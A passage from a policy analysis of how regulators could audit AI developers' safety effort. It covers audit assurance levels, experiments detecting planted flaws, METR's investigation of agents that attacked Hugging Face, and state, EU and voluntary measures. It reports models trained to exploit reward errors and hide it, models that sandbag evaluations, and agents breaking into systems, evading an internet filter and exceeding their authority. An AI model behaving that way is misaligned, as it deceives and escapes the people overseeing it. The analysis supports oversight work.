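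The EPA's Audit Policy puts the theory of self-reporting into practice. A firm that meets the policy's conditions pays no punitive fine, but the agency can still recover what the firm gained from the violation. This is close to the rule derived earlier, under which a developer that confesses returns its reward and pays nothing more.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that the EPA shifted inspections away from firms that voluntarily disclosed violations, apparently because it took disclosure as a sign that they were policing themselves. The EPA seems to have been right, since these firms went on to improve both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. Voluntary disclosure therefore helped the regulator identify firms that were making an effort.

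The firms that disclosed had not necessarily been better than others beforehand. In an earlier study, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if the EPA had recently inspected them or taken action against them, so voluntary disclosure depended on a credible threat. The disclosed violations also tended to be small. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico found that they were more often reporting failures, and less often illegal emissions, than the violations the EPA found itself. A similar policy for AI might bring in many reports of minor problems, such as late paperwork, and few of serious ones, such as stolen models.

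### What the schemes that separated firms had in common

None of these schemes separated firms perfectly. The Medicare scheme, the Audit Policy and the entry inspections of the Voluntary Protection Programs came closest, and in each the regulator had evidence beyond a firm's favourable account of itself. Medicare had each patient's bills, and the safety agency sent inspectors. Under the Audit Policy the evidence came from the firm, but a firm has little reason to invent a violation. Responsible Care had no such evidence in its early years, and bank supervisors relied on risk estimates that the banks had an incentive to lower.

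The favourable track also has to be worse than the alternative for firms it isn't meant for. A hospital with high costs would have owed Medicare money if it had stayed in the programme, and an unsafe factory would probably have failed its entry inspection, but a heavily polluting chemical company gave up almost nothing by joining Responsible Care. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the hospital's bill would be an audit it expects to fail, followed by a penalty it can't avoid.

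How a regulator treats firms that stay out also matters. Without routine inspections, firms would have had little reason to confess under the Audit Policy. The EPA could inspect disclosers less because it had inspectors who could visit everyone else. A government that introduced an AI menu as a substitute for ordinary enforcement would remove one of developers' reasons to choose honestly.

These regulators could also measure something simpler than effort, such as a patient's bill or a factory's injuries. Ofgem had years of spending records and still could not form an independent view of what some companies needed. An AI regulator would have to judge whether a developer had looked hard enough for dangers that may never appear, using records the developer had created.

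## What a deep audit of an AI developer can find, and what it costs

The audits in the earlier examples caught 80% of shirking developers, wrongly failed 5% of diligent ones and cost $40 million each, but these numbers were illustrative. Some real evidence is available to replace them. Most of it comes from tests of AI models, though, and a menu depends on audits of the companies that build them.

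### Models, security and conduct

Stein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of AI audit. A model audit tests what a system can do and how it behaves. A security audit looks for ways someone could steal the system or tamper with it, and a governance audit examines how the company makes decisions and whether it follows its own rules.

Safety effort shows up mainly in governance audits. A model that can't help with a cyberattack may come from a developer that worked hard on safeguards, or from one whose models are weak. Good security is better evidence, since it rarely happens by accident, but a company may guard its models only because they are valuable. The internal records examined in a governance audit can show effort more directly, such as how many chips a safety team requested and received, or whether managers released a model before its tests had finished. Such records would probably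 have settled much of the dispute over OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power.

Brundage and colleagues say that outside assessments currently focus much more on models than on how companies manage risk. They warn that an accurate audit of one system can still give a false picture of the company. Auditors might check a well-behaved flagship product and miss a riskier internal model, or approve settings that the company changes a week later. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, about 95% of the AI agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, so an audit of its public products would not have covered that model.

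Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies run the model tests that need access to a system's inner workings. They would leave governance and security audits to private firms under public oversight, because other industries already have such firms. Under a screening menu, private auditors would then be responsible for the most important evidence. Stein and colleagues also expect auditors chosen by the company to be lenient, so a regulator that uses private firms to judge effort should appoint them itself.

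### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues define such an audit as one in which independent outsiders check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Both tasks require secure access to information the company does not publish. The proposal covers developers whose systems are at most a year behind the best, and sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

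| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they should find | What they could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps in policies | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
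| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; records of computing power and decisions; staff from several departments | Negligence; broken internal rules; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
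| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all these developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They say one of the first AAL-1 audits was a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 was then very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but that heavy investment might make AAL-3 ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

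This timetable is awkward for a menu. A developer that joins the demanding track and skips the work has to mislead its auditors, but auditors at AAL-2 assume the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-2 therefore seems suited to sloppy developers, with AAL-3 needed for deliberate cheats. The menu could also lead to more cheating, since its reward gives careless developers a new reason to hide what they do.

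An AAL-2 audit might still catch crude cheating. To fake a year of safety work, a company would have to invent decision records and rely on employees in several departments to tell the same story. Exaggerating the computing power used for safety would be easier, because Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take such figures largely on trust. They also propose that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, which would have the same effect as treating silence as a bad sign when audits are voluntary.

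The levels describe what auditors should be able to find, but no trial has yet measured how often they find it. Some of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well, but their employers could gain from more demand for these assessments.

### How often auditors find planted flaws

To measure an audit's detection rate, someone has to know in advance what flaws the model has. Researchers have arranged this by training flaws into AI models and asking other people, or other AI systems, to find them.

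In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, one team trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four auditing teams discovered this. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on seeing samples of the model's training data, and the team that had no samples failed. These results suggest that access to training data matters, though four attempts on one model are too few to establish a detection rate.

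In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale, planting 14 behaviours such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 (one of Anthropic's smaller models), investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

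With ordinary chat access, the agent found the planted behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Such tools can reveal things that direct questions do not. For example, some models gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this by chatting. When a tool made these models write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

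On the models that were easiest to audit, access to a model's inner workings raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the best tool without such access reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same access made the agent slightly worse. One tool that relied on this access was supposed to make models more honest, but they often admitted to faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its overall success rate with that tool fell to 22.3%.

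If audits of companies had these detection rates, and the reward were 40 and the penalty 160, the regulator would have to audit just over a third of the companies on the favourable track at a detection rate of 58%, and 56% of them at 35.5%. The agent's average success rate was about 22% on the group of models that was hardest to audit, and at that rate the regulator would have to audit 90% of the companies on the track.

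Even these figures come from a lenient test, in which the agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. A regulator could hardly fine a company based on ten accusations if nine were wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect that flaws planted by such narrow training are easier to find than ones that arise naturally. However, a stronger AI system or a skilled human might do better than the agent. Every model in the main test had a planted behaviour, so the test did not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one.

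An exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did include innocent models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which were "sandbagging", or hiding their abilities in tests. The team gave models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the auditors. Three or four auditors then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

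They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three innocent ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, while tossing a coin would have averaged two and a half. Taylor and colleagues say that five models are too few to estimate detection rates.

The result probably overstates the danger of false alarms, since a diligent developer would not train its models to look suspicious. It is more worrying as evidence about cheating, because a developer could train a model to underperform in tests to avoid extra safety duties. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full abilities of every sandbagging model. This training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too, so it did not reliably identify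 those that were. A regulator could nevertheless require it before all dangerous-capability tests, without having to decide which developers were cheating.

All of these exercises tested whether auditors could find something wrong with a model, not whether they could tell that a company had cut its safety budget or ignored a warning from its staff. Such failures might be easier to detect, because employees can talk and budget records exist. They might also be harder to detect, because competent auditors can disagree about how much testing was enough, whereas a planted flaw is either present or not.

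### What METR could see at OpenAI

The review of the Hugging Face incident shows what outsiders can learn when a developer opens its records. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

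OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. They tested this set by picking 100 messages at random and checking whether it included the agents that had written them. They concluded that it covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor of a company's safety work could check for withheld files in the same way.

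Several things stayed closed:

- The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.
- They could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems themselves.
- The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the planned fixes were adequate.
- It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.
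- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR stated that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

The investigators therefore learned a great deal about what the agents had done but much less about how careful OpenAI had been. A regulator judging safety effort would mainly have wanted answers to the excluded questions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, also covering the causes in training and the planned remedies, could take weeks or months.

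Another problem was that the three investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves. They relied heavily on AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. Audits of large developers will probably depend on such tools, so the audits' detection rate will depend on how reliable the tools are.

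### Money, staff and time

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 or AAL-4. They describe the uncertainty in these forecasts as very high.

One actual figure comes from METR's review, in which investigators used about $400,000 of computing in six days, supplied free by OpenAI. That amount alone falls within the estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit, and it excludes the investigators' time. The estimates may therefore be too low for audits that involve reading millions of lines of AI output, although running a model probably costs OpenAI less than it charges customers.

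Even so, an AAL-2 audit looks far cheaper than the $40 million in the earlier examples. At $1 million each, auditing ten developers every year would cost $10 million a year, so money alone would be a poor reason to audit only a sample of them. A shortage of qualified people is more likely to be the limit. Brundage and colleagues describe a small pool of experts, many of whom own shares in the companies they would audit. Stein and colleagues suggest hundreds of public employees, and a government could pay that many qualified people more easily than it could find them. Two hundred people at $122,000 a year, the salary Stein and colleagues give for a cybersecurity analyst in nuclear power, would cost about $24 million in salaries.

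Cheaper audits would change two of the earlier results. A regulator that could not commit to audits in advance found a $40 million audit worthwhile only if at least a quarter of the developers on the favourable track were shirking. A $1 million audit would be worthwhile if at least one in 160 were. Where developers request their own audits, the fee had to be at least $8 million to deter shirkers from requesting one in the hope of passing, so the government would have to charge several times what a cheaper audit cost.

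Both calculations assume that the cheap audit still catches 80% of shirkers. If only AAL-3 can do that, a regulator needs teams that stay with each developer for years, and choosing a few developers at random makes more sense.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Several recent proposals would have the government set safety goals and license private verifiers, which would compete to certify developers. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an August 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, the Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, so a verifier could lose business by being strict. The pollution auditors in Gujarat missed most violations when factories hired them, which is strong evidence for this concern.

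The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that judged a developer too leniently would lose its own money when harm occurred, while a verifier might lose only its reputation.

Supporters of licensed verifiers reply that competition protects quality. Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision. According to AI Frontiers, they argue that legislators understand AI systems less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say that private verifiers are closer to the technology and that competition pushes them to improve their standards. In Hadfield's version, the government licenses the verifiers and holds them accountable for safety.

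However, verifiers compete to give developers what they want, and a careless developer wants an easy certificate. If every certificate brings the same reward, even a diligent developer has little reason to pay for a stricter one. The argument for competition works only if the government can recognise a lax verifier and revoke its licence, which requires it to repeat some of the audits. Without those repeat audits, a lax verifier could keep its good reputation for decades when harm is rare.

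Insurance has a similar weakness. An insurer that underestimated the risk could collect premiums for years before a catastrophe exposed the mistake, and the damage might then exceed everything the insurer owned. Developers would also presumably choose their insurers, although an insurer that attracted customers by ignoring risk would at least bear some of the losses. Insurance therefore seems more promising for moderate, fairly frequent harms than for catastrophes.

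A simpler arrangement for a menu would copy the Gujarat trial. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the regulator would assign licensed auditors and recheck their work. Auditors would still compete to keep their licences, but no developer could reward a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues accept that a fixed fee, paid regardless of the result, is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work. They want progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors, and at AAL-3 they would forbid payment by the audited company. They note that auditors in other fields often have to keep each client below 10% or 15% of their revenue. An auditor with no other business would need at least seven equally large clients to stay under 15%, and there may not be that many leading developers.

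Auditors can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but its investigators knew that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledged that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating the text, although they stood by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of entry would not have this concern.

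### Known, guessed and missing inputs

| Input to the audit condition | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Reward R | The regulator chooses it, but can only guess what faster approvals or lighter duties are worth to a developer |
| Penalty F | The law sets it, up to what the developer can pay |
| Audit rate p | The regulator chooses it, within limits set by the cost of audits (loosely estimated) and the supply of auditors |
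| Detection rate d | Measured for planted flaws in models; missing for a company's conduct |
| False-alarm rate f | Missing for conduct; the exercise with innocent models was too small to give a reliable figure |

With a reward of 40 and a penalty of 160, an audit must catch a shirking developer at least 20% of the time, or shirking is profitable even if the regulator audits every developer on the track every year. The false-alarm rate matters just as much, because a diligent developer that spends 20 on safety work will join only if audits fail diligent developers at most half as often as shirking ones. Audits that caught 58% of shirkers could wrongly fail at most 29% of diligent developers.

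A regulator could measure both rates before opening a menu by preparing realistic sets of company records, hiding a shortfall in safety work in some of them, and asking several teams of auditors to pick those out. Dozens of sets would be enough for a rough estimate, and the leading developers would not need to cooperate. The exercise would not show how well auditors cope with employees who lie to them, so the regulator should treat the measured detection rate as an upper limit.

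## What AI developers have done when they had a choice

AI developers have faced choices that resemble a screening menu, though not an actual menu like the ones for energy networks and telephone companies. California and Connecticut will let a developer ask for outside verification and cite it in court. The European Union has a code of practice that companies can sign, sign in part or refuse. In 2026 several developers also paused training, held back a model or made new safety promises, although no law required them to.

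### From compulsory private regulators to optional certificates

Both state laws grew out of Hadfield's idea of regulatory markets, which she set out with Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under that proposal, every AI developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator of its choice.

Dean Ball made the arrangement optional in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer that opted in and earned a private body's certificate would gain protection from lawsuits over what customers did with its models, while one that stayed out could still be sued as before. This two-track menu is much like Fryer's second. According to AI Frontiers, a nonprofit called Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation and backed a California bill, SB 813.

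### How California's reward shrank

The reward for certification shrank over the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). At first, a certificate would have been an affirmative defence, so a developer sued over an injury or property damage could have defeated the claim by proving that its model was certified. The next draft offered a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Later drafts dropped the presumption too.

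A 2026 draft came closer to a menu in another way. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new state commission would have written minimum standards, which covered what California law already required, and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded those requirements. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the removal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on 9 September.

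The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), tells a state agency to decide which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations", called verifiers here. It does not require any developer to be audited, despite the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The agency had until January 2028, but an executive order has since moved the deadline up to May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Developers cannot choose a verifier until the agency designates one.

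If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI system, an audit under a recognised standard will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Under this wording, a developer benefits from having an audit, whatever the auditor found. A developer that ignored its auditor's warnings could still cite the audit in court, although the other side could then cite the warnings.

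The amendments improved one part of the bill, the audit. In an earlier draft it tested whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety and reliability. In the final law it examines a company's internal controls and processes, which is closer to an audit of safety effort. But it covers only the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A clean audit would therefore show that a developer obeys the law but not whether it does much more than the law requires, which the advanced standards might have shown.

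### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut will run a trial from October 2027 to March 2031 in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers of AI models (Connecticut General Assembly, *Public Act No. 26-100*, 2026). An earlier bill would have had them check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to an official analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Under the final version, they judge models against best practice for preventing harm, so a certificate could show more than compliance with the law.

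| | California | Connecticut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obligation | None, unless the developer asks for an audit | None, unless the developer asks for verification; it must then meet the verifier's standard and make any corrections the verifier requires |
| Reward | A court may consider the audit | The developer may use its certificate as evidence when a private party sues over injury or property damage of a kind the verifier covers |
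| Check | An audit of internal controls | Verification, with a reassessment after any material change to the model |
| Penalty | None for failing the audit | A developer loses the use of its certificate if it was reckless, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction |

Connecticut's act keeps a developer's certificate out of any enforcement case that the attorney general or a state agency brings. This seems wise, because the voluntary schemes in other industries worked better when ordinary enforcement continued alongside them.

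A developer's choice of verifier might reveal more about its safety effort than its decision to use one. Each applicant to be a verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, its own measurements and its own targets. Developers must also take part in a way that is transparent to the public. If juries gave more weight to a certificate from a strict verifier, diligent developers would have a reason to choose a strict one and careless developers a lenient one. Jurors would need help to tell strict verifiers from lenient ones, though, and five rival definitions of acceptable risk could easily confuse them.

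The state can withdraw a verifier's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent, and the harm exposes a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. That gives verifiers a reason to be careful about frequent harms. The threat is weak for catastrophes, since a lax verifier could easily get through a pilot of three and a half years without one.

The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then, the evaluators will have few injuries and even fewer finished lawsuits to study. They may consider how many companies took part, but a high number could mean only that verification was easy. A list of developers that applied, failed, or withdrew before the verifier finished would tell them more about whether the pilot separates developers by safety effort.

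### What help in court is worth

Protection from lawsuits is an awkward reward for a screening menu, because it is worth most to the developer that expects the most lawsuits. In the example used for Fryer's menus, the safe firm expected to pay $10 million a year in damages and the risky firm $100 million. If courts cut damages by a fifth for firms with a certificate, the certificate is worth $2 million a year to the safe firm and $20 million to the risky one.

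Suppose verification costs 1, catches 80% of careless firms and wrongly fails 5% of diligent ones. The safe firm already does the safety work, so it gains 0.95 × 2 − 1 = 0.9 by applying. The risky firm gains 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3 by applying without doing that work, so the third condition for separation fails and both firms apply.

A higher fee would make matters worse, because the safe firm stops applying when the fee reaches 1.9, while the risky firm keeps applying until the fee reaches 4. No fee can separate the two unless verification catches more than about 90% of careless firms.

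The result changes if a failed verification counts against a firm. Suppose the verifier's report reaches the court and raises damages by a fifth. The safe firm still gains 0.8, but the risky firm now expects to lose 13, so it doesn't seek verification. Neither state's law guarantees that a failure will count against the firm. A companion law in California, AB 1405, comes close, since it requires auditors to list the deficiencies they find and to keep their reports for at least ten years. Someone suing a developer could presumably ask the court for the report.

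A developer might avoid creating such a report by ending the audit once it expected to fail. California could prevent this by requiring auditors to tell the state about every audit a developer abandons. This seems an easy way to bring both laws much closer to a working menu.

Even without that change, a certificate would be some evidence that a firm is safe. If equal numbers of safe and risky firms applied, 95% of the safe ones and 20% of the risky ones would pass, so about 83% of certified firms would be safe. However, this sorting would come entirely from the verifier's test rather than from the firms' choices.

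Neither law does much about catastrophes. If an accident causes 1,000 of harm and the firm can pay only 300, the firm gains nothing when a court cuts the award from 1,000 to 800, so it has no reason to pay for verification, however safe it is.

### The European code: signing, signing in part and refusing

Developers have already chosen whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which came out in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to providers of the most capable models. Those that sign it agree to write a safety framework, assess each model's risks, bring in outside evaluators and report serious incidents.

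The EU's AI Act imposes duties on these companies whether or not they sign the code, which is one way to show that they meet those duties. Companies that sign get easier supervision. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the code and might take their commitments into account when setting fines. Companies that do not sign have to show that they comply by other means, and can expect more requests for information.

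OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

The developers' choices are weak evidence that Meta was careless and the full signatories were diligent. xAI accepted the chapter on safety and rejected the other two, so the burden of safety work was probably not its main objection. Meta was then releasing models that anyone could download, and some safety duties are harder to meet for such models because the developer can't monitor their use or withdraw them later. Meta's refusal might therefore reflect how it distributed its models as much as how careful it was. The code also did not distinguish the full signatories from one another, although they include most of the leading Western developers.

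Companies also made these choices a year before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules. Until August 2026, a company could sign the code and neglect it while risking little more than bad publicity. Since then, the maximum fine has been 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $40 billion could owe $1.2 billion. With a reward of 40 and a detection rate of 80%, a fine that large would deter shirking even if the Commission audited only one signatory in 25 each year.

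The Commission therefore has a large enough F, but it will have difficulty finding out who deserves it. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) notes that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. They could help the Commission assess developers without relying on what developers report. Two months of enforcement is too short a time to judge whether companies outside the code really face closer supervision. If they do not, signing will bring extra commitments and no reward, and more companies may follow Meta.

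### Rules that sort developers by size

Other legislators have decided to give developers no choice. Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in 2026, requires audits by independent third parties. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, identifies this requirement as the main difference between SB 315 and similar laws in California and New York. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require audits nationally. As introduced in July, it covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and divides them by size.

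| | Large developer | Very large developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework | The same audit, and an assessment by a licensed verifier of whether its safeguards are adequate |

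A developer must exceed both amounts to enter a category. A company that spent $10 billion on AI but sold almost nothing, perhaps because it kept its best models for its own research, would not even count as large. This gap is serious because a model can cause harm before anyone sells it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Unlike the assessment, the yearly audit compares a company's conduct with its own promises, so a developer that promises little has less to fear from it. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, but a developer that exceeded them would give its auditor more to criticise and receive nothing in return. Congress could create a menu by offering a reward, such as fewer reporting duties, for a stricter framework. Diligent developers would then have a reason to promise more, and the audit the bill already requires would check whether they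 kept their promises.

The assessment is harder both to evade and to carry out. Its verifier has to judge whether a developer has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that the expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Competent verifiers could disagree widely about this judgment, which would raise the false-alarm rate for diligent developers and make it easier for careless ones to dispute a bad result.

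The bill's incentives for verifiers are much like the "vigilant" payments that Bova and colleagues recommend for private auditors. A verifier loses its licence if the models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier therefore has a reason to look for problems even when it expects a developer to be safe.

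Compulsory audits still need a penalty large enough to deter shirking. In the running example, skipping the safety work saves a diligent developer 20 and a careless one 60. If auditors visit every developer every year, catch 80% of shirkers and wrongly fail 5% of the others, the fine has to be at least 80 to make the careless developer do the work. Zweifel-Keegan says the state laws cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million, which would not deter either type in this example. A draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation would have to last at least 80 days for the fine to be large enough to deter the careless developer.

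A company's size doesn't show whether it is diligent, and neither does its track if it couldn't choose that track. But a regulator that audits every very large developer doesn't need to infer how diligent each one is from the track it chooses. The case for a menu is stronger among smaller developers, which are more numerous.

### A pledge withdrawn, and pauses after incidents

A developer's voluntary action reveals its safety effort if a careless developer would have lost too much by doing the same. Anthropic once promised in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

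Anthropic's original promise was a weak signal because a careless developer could have made it too. Anthropic did not have to do anything under the promise until it required a pause, and the company could rewrite it before then. Withdrawing the promise is also weak evidence that Anthropic is careless, since a careless developer might have found it easier to leave the promise in place and ignore it.

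The new wording suggests that the cost of a developer's safety effort depends on what its rivals do, as in the earlier example of two competitors. If a regulator wanted such promises to last, it could make them a condition of the favourable track. A developer that withdrew a promise would then lose its reward.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, although the news site Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)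 that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses cost money, but a careless developer would probably have paused too, because a company that carries on as before after a public incident risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers. If, for example, 95% of diligent developers and 80% of careless ones would pause after such an incident, seeing a pause would raise the chance that a developer is diligent from 50% to only 54%. If 20% of diligent developers but only 2% of careless ones would pause when nothing had gone wrong, seeing a pause then would raise that chance from 50% to 91%.

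The pauses were also short. Two weeks is little time for a company that releases a few major models a year, so a careless developer could probably have accepted the delay too.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September. It said it would stop all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Accounts of the cause differ. The Press Trust of India (2026), citing OpenAI's report, traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press (2026) linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

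An open-ended pause is better evidence than a two-week pause, if it lasts. But OpenAI alone decides when its safeguards are good enough, and outsiders can't easily check that the paused work has stopped. Records of the company's computing use would show whether it has.

The companies' disclosures may be more informative than their pauses. Hugging Face had already made the July attack public when OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet for long. By contrast, few outsiders would have noticed one agent's question to a chatbot. A company that finds such an event must be monitoring its training, and a company that reports it gives up a chance to look better. The same applies to Anthropic's disclosure, although its incidents dated back to April, so the company had either missed them or kept them to itself for up to three months.

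### A model held back

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra appears to be the most expensive of these acts. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October 2026. Reuters (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is some evidence of safety effort, since OpenAI had to run the tests and take the results seriously. A developer that did less testing might not have found that the model exceeded its authority, and would then have released it without knowing. But a company that cared only about profit could also have shelved the model for fear that it would damage customers' systems, particularly with regulators and senators already investigating the Hugging Face attack.

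The cost was also smaller than it looks. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue from a slightly newer model until it could repair or replace that model. As with Anthropic's delayed release of Claude in 2023, outsiders cannot tell how much the company gave up by waiting.

### Evaluators inside the company, and an accord that everyone signed

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

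This could become the best signal of the year, because a careless developer has more to lose from the evaluators than a diligent one. Both give up some secrecy and staff time, but the careless one must also let outsiders watch it cut corners, or spend a great deal to hide that from people who are there every day. So far it is only a pledge, and both companies gave up about as little by making it as OpenAI did by promising computing power in 2023. Its value will depend on who chooses the evaluators, whether they can search the company's records themselves, and whether they can publish a bad finding without permission.

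California may take the decision away from the companies. Mondaq reports that Newsom's executive order asks for recommendations by 16 November on placing verifiers inside leading AI companies and having them check safety frameworks and risk assessments. If the state made this compulsory, having verifiers would no longer distinguish a diligent developer from a careless one. That seems a good exchange, because the state would get direct evidence of each developer's safety work instead of inferring it from whether the developer chose to have verifiers.

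The White House accord of 29 September, which nobody can enforce in court, shows how little a promise reveals when developers give up nothing by making it. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes it as a voluntary agreement by technology leaders to "self-police" AI development. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

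Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all signed the accord, as did the chip company Nvidia. The five developers had split three ways over the European code, which carried the prospect of fines. A regulator looking only at the accord would have no reason to prefer one developer to another. The accord could still be useful if the companies appoint external auditors with real access, because the appointments would vary in quality and outsiders could compare them.

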